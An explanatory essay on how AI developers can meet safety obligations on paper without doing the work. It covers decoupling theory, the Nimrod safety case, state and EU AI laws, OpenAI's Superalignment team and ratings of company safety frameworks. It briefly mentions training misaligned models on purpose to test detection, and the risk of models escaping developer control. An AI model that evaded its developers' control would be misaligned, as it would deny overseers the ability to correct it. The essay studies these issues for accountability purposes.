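# Nominal compliance with AI safety obligations: how organisations satisfy them on paper, and how that is detected

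## What nominal compliance is, and the AI safety duties open to it

Nominal compliance means meeting an obligation in form while doing little of the work it is meant to produce. The form may be a registration, a document, a post on an organisation chart or a certificate. Sociologists have written about it since the 1970s, mostly among schools, hospitals and employers. Accident investigators and economists have since found it in aircraft maintenance, pollution control and research subsidies.

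Nominal compliance matters in AI because developers fulfil many of their safety duties by writing and filing documents. The best known of these documents is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. They wrote that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law.

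Alder and Birch are two imaginary AI developers, both large enough to fall under California's AI safety law. Every three months, each must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk from the models it uses in-house. At Alder, eight people work on that assessment full time. They have their own computing budget and test each model before colleagues may use it, and last spring they held one back for six weeks while engineers fixed a fault. Birch also lists eight people under "safety". Seven are product engineers who meet for an hour each quarter to talk through a list of risks. The eighth, a lawyer, takes the previous summary, changes the dates and model names, and sends it in. Both summaries give the team's size, describe a process and list the risks considered, so an official who has only these two documents cannot tell which company did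 the work.

Birch has a shell unit, which is a team, laboratory or office that appears on a register or chart but has too few people, resources or powers to do its stated job.

### Fraud, open breach and honest failure

Fraud requires a knowingly false statement made for gain. Birch's summary may not contain one, since eight people do belong to the team and they did discuss the risks. But the same conduct can be nominal compliance under a vague duty and fraud under a precise one. If the state required the lawyer to certify that staff had tested every model, he would be lying by signing. California can fine a large developer for a materially false statement about its compliance, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

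Relabelling is close to this border. It means reporting ordinary spending or staff under a category that earns a benefit or meets a duty, as Birch does with its seven product engineers. Whether such a report is false depends on how precisely the authority has defined the category.

Open non-compliance is much easier to see than nominal compliance. The company files nothing, and anyone with a list of those who should have filed can see that it is missing. Taking a different lawful route is not a breach. Meta, for instance, declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the underlying law still applies to it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that companies in this position must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

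Honest work that fails is the hardest of the three to distinguish from nominal compliance. A competent team can test a model thoroughly and still miss the fault that later does the damage, so an accident does not prove that its safety unit existed only on paper. Catastrophes are also rare enough that Alder and Birch could both go for years without one, so a clean record does not prove that the unit worked. Outcomes are little help here, though they would settle the matter in most lines of business, and anyone who wants to tell the two companies apart has to look at the work itself. They need substance indicators, such as Alder's six-week delay. These are observable facts, like staff time, spending or a changed decision, that are hard to produce without doing the work.

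### Decoupling: why organisations build structures they do not use

Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's formal structure and what its members do *decoupling*. This use of the term goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). The paper set out to explain why researchers who observed organisations kept finding rules that staff broke and decisions that nobody carried out, when the theory of the time held that departments, job titles and rules exist because they coordinate work.

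They answered that an organisation also needs outsiders to regard it as proper. Courts, insurers, investors and governments share ideas about what a responsible organisation has, and one that adopts the expected parts gains support and protection whether or not those parts do anything. Safety was one of their examples. Once environmental safety became a recognised public concern, companies needed safety departments, rules and programmes. A "No Smoking" sign protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

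When these parts fit the daily work badly, close inspection would only create a public record of the mismatch, so the organisation keeps its formal structure separate from the work. Meyer and Rowan described several ways of doing this. Managers hand the activity to professionals and stop watching it. They replace goals the organisation could fail to meet with ones it cannot, as when a hospital undertakes to treat patients rather than cure them. They let performance data lapse, and inspection continues only as ceremony. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments also tend to accept credentials at face value, because they are more comfortable with a settled relationship than with one that rests on inspection.

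The theory also predicts that the gap should be widest where output is hardest to judge. A buyer or a government can inspect each car and reject the bad ones, so a car maker cannot drift far from its own blueprint. It is harder to discredit a school leaver, and schools drift further. AI safety work seems much closer to schooling than to car making, since its product is the absence of a rare event.

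Meyer and Rowan offered propositions for others to test and measured nothing themselves, so their paper gives a reason to expect decoupling but no estimate of how common it is. They also refused to condemn it. They wrote that the confidence that ceremony creates is "in no way fraudulent" and may even draw the best efforts out of people who have to work under ill-fitting rules.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied the idea to legal duties. The United States Civil Rights Act forbade discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out what compliance meant, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* recounts from her 1992 article. Her book *Working Law* (2016) extended the account to the courts. Employers adopted practices that appeared to prohibit discrimination but did little to change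 it, and over time judges came to interpret compliance in line with those practices, according to the review essay *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019). This is called symbolic compliance. In Edelman's account, it thrives where the law is ambiguous, where no clear measure of outcomes exists, and where lawyers and other intermediaries stand between the rule and the firm.

AI safety law already meets the first two conditions. There is no agreed measure of how much catastrophic risk a developer has removed, and the European code refers to "appropriate" resources without specifying an amount. If Edelman's pattern holds, regulators and courts will later judge whether a framework is adequate by comparing it with the ones companies write in these early years.

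Nominal compliance need not be deliberate. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations, and found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination from the centre, some of the gaps were deliberate and others emerged unintentionally. A sample of 17 firms cannot establish how often each happens, but the finding is a good reason not to infer intent from nominal compliance alone.

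### Two gaps, and the Nimrod safety case

So far decoupling has meant a policy that people do not practise. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this the policy–practice gap and argue that another kind, the means–ends gap, has become more common and more consequential. Here people carry out the policy faithfully and at some expense, but the activity does not serve its purpose. Growing pressure for accountability helps to produce this gap by pushing organisations to do what their policies say, even in fields where nobody knows how the prescribed activity relates to the goal. As a result, Bromley and Powell expect internal structures to grow more complex, reform to continue without end, and organisations to divert resources from their main task.

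Their argument is based on a review of earlier research, and some theorists object to using one term for both gaps, because the older idea concerns what people take for granted and the newer one concerns measurable cause and effect. The distinction is still useful to a regulator. An inspector can find a policy–practice gap by watching whether staff follow the policy, but finding a means–ends gap requires knowing whether the policy works, which is a scientific question that is often unresolved.

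The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft illustrates the means–ends gap. A safety case is a documented argument about a system's hazards and how its operators control them. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team compiled the Nimrod's between 2001 and 2005, with the firm QinetiQ as independent adviser. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that those involved had assumed an aircraft that had flown for thirty years was safe anyway, and that the exercise became paperwork. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Among these was the fire hazard that most probably destroyed the aircraft, which the ministry's team later rated "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

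In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

The Nimrod case also involved a policy–practice gap, because the ministry's team failed to follow its own safety management plan. But the team and its contractors did a great deal of work, over four years and at a cost of several hundred thousand pounds, and still missed the main danger. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, added that the engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in drawing up the safety case and that very few of them knew it existed. He described a wider culture of "paper safety" in which consultants who might never have seen an aircraft type wrote its safety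 case, sometimes leaving the job to secretaries. He still thought safety cases invaluable when properly used. He recommended that the ministry keep them, write them in-house and rename them "risk cases", so that authors would start from the hazards rather than from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe.

A means–ends gap can look much like honest failure. One fair way to tell the two apart is to ask whether anybody would have noticed if the activity had been finding nothing, and changed the method. It appears that nobody would have done so for the Nimrod.

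### When paper is cheaper than work

Some nominal compliance grows by accident, but organisations also have a plain financial reason for it. Let S be the cost of doing the real work, including the paperwork that goes with it, and s the cost of the paperwork alone. Let p be the chance that somebody detects the shell, and L everything the organisation loses if that happens. An organisation that does the work pays S. One that produces only the paper pays s and can expect to lose a further pL. Paper is cheaper when s + pL is less than S, or, after rearranging, when

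S − s > pL

The left side is the saving from leaving the work undone, and the right side is the expected price of getting caught.

To apply the formula to invented numbers, suppose a real safety unit costs a developer $20 million a year and the paperwork alone costs $1 million. The chance of detection in a year is 5%, and detection would cost $100 million. Doing only the paperwork saves $19 million and carries an expected loss of $5 million, so the developer is $14 million better off. The real unit would be cheaper if the chance of detection rose above 19%, or if the loss from detection rose above $380 million.

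California's law caps the fine at $1 million per violation. If L were only that fine, the shell would still save a company $18 million with a single violation, even if detection were certain. No amount of inspection would deter the company unless it faced fines for many separate violations.

L is normally larger than the fine, for several reasons. Violations can add up. The law also lets employees who assess or manage critical safety risks sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting, and according to the National Law Review they may also seek an injunction. Meyer and Rowan attributed further losses, such as higher insurance premiums and legal liability, to lost legitimacy. A developer might also lose customers, government contracts and staff who joined because they believed in the safety work, and it might bring stricter rules on itself. The total for an AI company is uncertain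 and probably varies a good deal between a firm that sells itself on safety and one that does not.

L can also be smaller than it looks. If the duty requires only a document, a company that produces one has broken no rule, and exposure brings it little more than embarrassment. The American state laws are meant to prevent this by making a developer's promises in its own framework legally binding, but that gives companies a reason to promise less.

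The chance of detection is the term outsiders know least about. It rises when employees can safely speak up, since they know whether the eight people on the chart do any work. It also rises with back-checks, which test an auditor by independently repeating a measurement the auditor has already reported. In a random enquiry, investigators draw cases by lot and examine each one fully. This also lets them estimate the rate of false claims in the whole population, including among those nobody had suspected.

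The formula describes a single decision-maker who calculates, but Crilly and colleagues found gaps that nobody had decided on. It also leaves out the benefits of real work to the company itself, such as avoided accidents. A company that expects such benefits should subtract them from S, and it needs less policing. The most important limit is that the formula covers only the policy–practice gap. An organisation in a means–ends gap already pays roughly S but gets no safety for the money. Higher fines and more frequent inspections will not help there, and may do harm if they push staff to spend even more time on proof of compliance.

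### Present AI duties

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share one design and apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and reserves most of its duties for "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The catastrophes covered are those that kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example through biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a loss of control over the model.

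The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, and its AI Office can add or exempt individual models. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, describes one way to comply. The American and European systems also differ in who can read the documents. In the American states, a large developer must publish its framework on its website, where journalists, rivals and former employees can compare it with what they know. In Europe, the developer gives the full framework to the AI Office and publishes a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

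The European code regulates safety work more directly. Signatories must give the people responsible for risk appropriate staff, money and computing power. They should also give evaluators adequate time with a model before release, and the code recommends at least twenty business days. Birch would find these resources awkward to supply, and an official can check for them in payrolls and access logs. The word "appropriate" is again the weak point.

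Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit, every year from 2028. METR reads the duty as purely procedural, with the auditor checking whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe. Such an audit could expose a policy–practice gap, but it would pass a developer that faithfully follows a useless framework. British rail safety had the same difficulty two decades ago. As Haddon-Cave recalled in his speech, witnesses told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

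The newest item is a voluntary White House accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No statute backs the accord, so for a company that signs it and does nothing, L consists only of losses other than fines.

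The table gives the state and European duties as METR summarised them on 28 July 2026.

| Duty | What must exist on paper | Who receives it | Who may check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in effect since 1 January 2026) | Safety framework, report with each new frontier model, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for summaries and incidents | The Attorney General, who can sue for civil penalties |
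| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (duties since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Risk assessment and mitigation; under the code, also a framework, model reports and incident reports | The European AI Office; the public gets summaries where necessary | The AI Office; under the code, independent external evaluators |
| RAISE Act, New York (from 1 January 2027) | As in California, with a more detailed framework | The public; the Department of Financial Services for incidents, within 72 hours | The state, with fines similar to California's |
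| SB 315, Illinois (from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028) | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly audit report | The public; the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General | An independent auditor whom the developer hires; both state bodies may ask for the unredacted report |
| White House accord (signed 29 September 2026, voluntary) | Internal controls and a board committee | No statutory recipient; Trump said he would name an overseer | An external auditor |

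## Safety teams at AI developers

A safety team is a group of employees whose stated job is to study or reduce the harm their company's AI models could do. Some teams test new models for dangerous abilities, and others research alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Developers largely decide for themselves how many people a team gets and what it may do.

An outsider can judge a safety team by its staff, computing power, published work and authority over releases. A team can do well on some of these and badly on others, as OpenAI's Superalignment team seems to have done.

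### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 to work on superintelligence, meaning future AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that they had no way of steering a superintelligent system and set themselves four years to find one.

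OpenAI's team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then to run it on a very large scale. The team would use AI models to help people judge the output of other models, search automatically for bad behaviour, and train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests caught them. This takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute", so a pledge of compute was central to the plan. OpenAI promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years.

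The promise could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. Under the last reading, a company could give the team 2% a year for three years and 14% in the fourth, and still reach 20%. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for *Fortune* (Kahn, 2024), cites a person familiar with the team who said that nobody ever told its members which reading applied.

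The words "to date" also tied the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If, for illustration, the company's computing power doubled every year after that, 5% of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of its total after one year and about 0.6% after three.

Kahn's article appeared on 21 May 2024, days after the team had ended. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it never got close to 20%. It drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and the sources said that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budget rounds. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a much later summary of a New Yorker investigation, reports that the investigation found the team received 1–2% of compute. The summary does not specify the total on which the percentage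 is based, so the figure is only a rough indication.

The sources agreed that compute was short but not on when the shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work. According to the sources, he was the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the start.

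All of these people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known of this provision, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing its paperwork. Anonymity makes the account harder to check, but six people is a fair number for a team of this size, and Leike said something similar under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

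OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024), also in *Fortune*, cited a Bloomberg report that the company would merge the team into its broader research efforts.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike publicly. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work on future ones. In the reply as Kahn reports it, they did not say how much compute the team had received.

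It is unclear whether OpenAI broke its promise. More than three of the four years remained when the team closed, so a small amount in the first year was no breach if the promise allowed most of the compute to come later. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI also dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could argue that compute used elsewhere in the company counted. An outsider would need OpenAI's compute records and an agreed definition of alignment work to settle the question. If Kahn's sources are right, though, the team did not get the resources that the public had good reason to think it had. It was still not fully a shell unit, because its researchers produced real work.

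The departures continued after the team closed. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August 2024, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

### People

A safety team's headcount is easy for a company to report but also easy for readers to misjudge. OpenAI staffed Superalignment partly from its existing alignment team, and Leike said that most of that team had joined the new one (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023). The launch therefore added fewer safety researchers than the size of the new team suggests. Closing the team also did not necessarily remove 25 safety researchers, since they could have continued the same work under other managers.

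The broadest comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered public documents, test results and press reports on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions, including some on its safety teams. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains covering 37 indicators. Each expert graded only the domains they were qualified to judge and could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

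None of the 37 indicators measures headcount or share of computing power, but having a safety team still affected the grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers, have published no safety framework of their own, but the experts raised their grades in that domain slightly because both have dedicated safety teams. They received D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no framework either, received F. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. Birch, the imaginary developer with seven product engineers on its safety list, might well get a slightly higher grade for reporting a safety team.

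The Index's harshest criticism of staffing is of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where it found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter and summer editions. It had answered the previous survey but did not answer this one, so the assessment lacks its own account. The lack of evidence could mean that xAI has no serious team, or that it has one and does not talk about it. In its risk management framework of August 2025, the company said it intends to publish information on its adherence to the framework and its internal use of AI. Those disclosures, together with the names of responsible staff and the hours they work, would help show which is true.

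Anthropic, which came first in the Index, stated in August 2026 that about 150 product engineers had moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. The figure is self-reported, and its significance depends on how the engineers are divided among the three fields, because reliability can include keeping a paid service online, which any software company would do anyway. It also depends on how long they stay and whether they still have product deadlines.

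Payroll records and reporting lines from before and after the move would confirm that it took place. Work logs would show what the engineers now do, and the company's product plans should show what it postponed because of the move. An auditor would not have to examine all 150 people. If 20 of them had not really changed jobs, an auditor who thoroughly checked 20 people chosen at random would have a little under a 5% chance of missing all the false cases. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the large majority had moved, though it would not establish that the new work made anyone safer.

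### Computing power

Compute is in one respect a better measure than headcount, because two teams cannot use the same chip at the same moment, whereas a company can easily add a product engineer to the safety list. Large developers also have to schedule the use of their machines, so the records should exist, but developers rarely publish them. What is known about Superalignment came from people who spoke to journalists after things had gone wrong.

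Even accurate compute records would require a decision about what counts as safety work. In 2023, OpenAI listed reinforcement learning from human feedback among its alignment techniques. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes a model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes a chatbot more pleasant and useful to paying customers. A company could relabel all such training as safety work, with some justification, and report a large share of compute without giving its safety researchers any.

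For outsiders to be able to check a pledge of a share of computing capacity, it would have to specify the period, the total the share is taken from, which activities qualify, whether unused capacity carries over, and who can refuse a request. The Superalignment pledge gave the percentage and the four-year period but left almost everything else open to interpretation.

### Published work

Outsiders can directly examine only one output of a safety team, its published research. For its indicator on technical safety research, the Future of Life Institute started from a list kept by AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' safety practices. The list was last updated in September 2025, and the institute added later papers and companies that the list did not cover. It counted research relevant to extreme risks, such as work on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and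 tests for dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic and OpenAI each received D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as humans. Google DeepMind received D and the other six companies F. According to the institute's summary, the three leaders scored higher only because they had stronger records in research and in supporting outside researchers. The experts found that none of the three had an explicit strategy for keeping such systems under control. Safety papers are therefore not a reliable measure of safety, since a company can lead its industry in publishing them without knowing how it would handle the systems it intends to build. This is close to what Bromley and Powell call a means–ends gap.

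Papers can also appear while a team is short of resources. In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. According to Kahn's sources, the team's requests for compute were already being refused, and the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. The team would have looked productive to anyone judging it by its publications that winter. Research takes months to write up, so papers tend to reflect the staffing and budget of an earlier period.

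Counting papers can also understate a good team's work. Some safety findings are too dangerous to publish because they describe how to get around a safeguard, and others interest only the engineers who build the product. A team of testers may write no papers and still find a fault that delays a launch.

Reports on particular models show more of such testers' daily work, because they state what the team tried and found. Outsiders can also learn from what these reports omit. The Index's experts criticised xAI for publishing no data on its models' ability to do AI research. They also noted that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models under review. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much an AI system increases people's ability to cause harm. They are slow and expensive, which makes them hard to fake and perhaps explains why no company had run them.

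### Authority over releases

A safety team may have staff, chips and a good publication record without affecting any of its company's products. The authority to hold back a model is probably the most important of the four measures, and public documents are vaguest about it.

The Future of Life Institute found weak or unclear authority at most of the developers that have published a framework. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could stop a deployment without senior executives' agreement. Meta's framework does not give the board power over deployment decisions, and xAI's framework names no decision-maker, advisory body or audit body. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and shares unredacted risk reports with many employees, so more people would notice if managers ignored a warning.

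A safety team can have real influence even if it can be overruled, since someone has to make the final decision, and in most companies that is the chief executive. It would be more useful for a company to disclose how often the team advised delay and what the company then did. Even that record could be ambiguous. If a team never objects, the models may be safe, the team may have learned that objecting is pointless, or managers may consult it so early that they settle disagreements before anyone writes them down.

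OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished only after the company's own staff had used the model widely for some time. Advice at that stage can still affect the public release, but it is too late to prevent harm from use inside the company.

A safety team can also lose authority without any change to the organisation chart. The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally when a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it with anything durable. A safety team can cite such a pledge in an argument with a product manager, and it loses that support when the company rewrites the policy.

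| Company | Overall score (A+ is 4.3) | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | C- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
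| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

These scores, from the summer 2026 Index, measure disclosure as well as conduct. The institute counts answering its survey as an indicator, so a company that does not respond loses marks for that and again for whatever its answers would have revealed. Another indicator is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now, but a developer might reject that call and still run a good safety team. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the seven disagreed.

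The governance column barely covers the powers of safety teams. One of its indicators concerns the company's legal structure, and the other three concern whistleblowing, which affects the chance that anybody detects a shell team. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The experts also judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not handled whistleblowing cases in line with their policies. Outside evaluators embedded in a company might see some of what employees see, and according to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of this.

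### What staff say about titles without power

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related matters. Most of the studies relied on interviews, typically with a few dozen people.

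More than 120 of the 161 mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff describe severely understaffed teams, with software engineers going to model development first. Jobs for designers, user researchers and policy specialists are often insecure where they exist at all. Product teams set the budgets and timetables for many responsible-AI workers, which leaves them time for only a superficial test. Senior managers frequently resist their work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

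Some participants in these studies feared that their procedures were becoming a "check-the-box" exercise, and others described fairness tests as performative. One group of studies looked at finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy or discrimination laws already apply. Companies there often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned staff with the expertise to do it. Employees themselves described this policy–practice gap, and most seem to have regretted it. Many reported stress and burnout from trying to do the job properly without the means.

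Deng and colleagues also found considerable improvement. Before about 2022, responsible-AI work usually depended on individuals who took it up on their own initiative. Later studies describe specialist posts, regular procedures for fairness testing and review boards that span several departments. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. Staff say that regulation, including laws that had yet to take effect, helped them get resources.

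The figure of 120 counts studies that mention the problem, and one frustrated interviewee may be enough for a mention, so it does not mean that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. People with complaints may be more willing to give interviews, although companies may also steer researchers towards their better teams. Only nine of the studies included anyone from Asia. Much of the research concerns fairness and explainability in ordinary products, so it may not apply to the small groups that study catastrophic risk at frontier developers. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry but are also connected to one of its largest companies. Still, many research groups reported much the same complaints from 2019 to 2025, and these resemble what Leike described at OpenAI.

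### When safety work is spread across product teams

Closing a safety team may sometimes be harmless or even useful. Engineers who build a model make hundreds of decisions that affect its safety, and a separate team may hear of them only when they are hard to reverse. Safety specialists who work alongside the engineers can influence those decisions early. A company that moves its safety staff into product teams could be avoiding one of the mistakes made in the Nimrod safety case, which outsiders wrote without the aircraft's own engineers and crews.

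OpenAI's statements are consistent with this view. In 2023 it expected many teams to contribute to alignment, and a year later Altman and Brockman wrote of a "very tight feedback loop" and of harmony between safety and capabilities. The industry research also gives the view some support. Deng and colleagues describe developers who now test for fairness out of habit, especially where their employer helps them learn to use the tools. The Future of Life Institute lists as a strength that Alibaba Cloud divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and the company's general security team.

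The same research also suggests risks in spreading safety staff across product teams. A specialist in a product team usually answers to a manager whose targets are launches and revenue, and many of the complaints in the review come from people who had to work within a product team's schedule. Spreading the staff out can also leave nobody to argue for a safety budget. Superalignment reportedly had trouble getting compute even when led by a chief scientist, and researchers scattered through the company would have less influence. Dispersal also makes outside checking harder, because a journalist or regulator can more easily ask what happened to a team of 25 than to a tenth of the working time of 250 engineers.

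Closing a safety team is weak evidence on its own that a company has cut its safety work. The evidence would be much stronger if the former members had stopped doing safety work, or if their compute had gone to product training. A company could show that the work continued by publishing the former members' new roles, the share of their time still spent on safety, and the projects that were kept.

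It should also state which kind of safety work continued. Superalignment studied systems that did not yet exist, and such research does not obviously fit in a team that has to ship a product next quarter. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI described this research as an addition to its existing work on current models. More testing of current models may be valuable, and may even increase the total amount of safety work, but it does not replace research on how to control much more capable ones.

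## Safety frameworks and California's frontier AI law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) holds large developers to the safety frameworks they publish. Before it took effect, a developer that broke a voluntary safety promise risked criticism but no fine. The law lists subjects that a framework must cover but lets each company decide what to promise, so its value depends a good deal on those promises.

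### Promises without a penalty

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies but assigned no one to check compliance. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed in July 2023, and eight more signed that September. Apple joined in July 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find faults, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

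Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments. The researchers looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately judged every company on every indicator, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and settled the remaining cases with their co-authors.

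On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because half of the companies make no such models, and many of those received full scores because they had nothing to mark. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other area.

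Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure fits the rest of their data. Eleven companies scored zero and the other five met no more than two of the three indicators, so the average could not have exceeded 21%.

The scores measure disclosure, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. High scores need the same caution as low ones. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined a consortium set up by the US government. Only seven showed that a forum they belonged to shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information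 with the government. Joining a consortium takes little effort, so membership is weak evidence of substantive compliance.

Some commitments were also too vague to score properly. Companies promised to work on "protecting children", for example, without saying how. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta therefore got the point for its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

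At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks and keep to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that existed by late 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

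Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards against the risks | 21% | 54% |
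| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: measuring them against a limit | 17% | 39% |

Across all four parts, such a company would score 54%, three times the median. The difficulty of the subject therefore cannot fully explain the low scores, since at least one competitor has already committed to each of those practices. The gap is widest in governance, where AI developers can borrow practices from other industries without solving any scientific problem. Even so, seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

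The frameworks shared several other gaps. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. For loss of control, meaning a model acting outside its developer's control, the companies mostly described research they hoped to do. They avoided firm commitments on major decisions such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". Several judged their risk relative to that of competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards without any company breaking its commitments.

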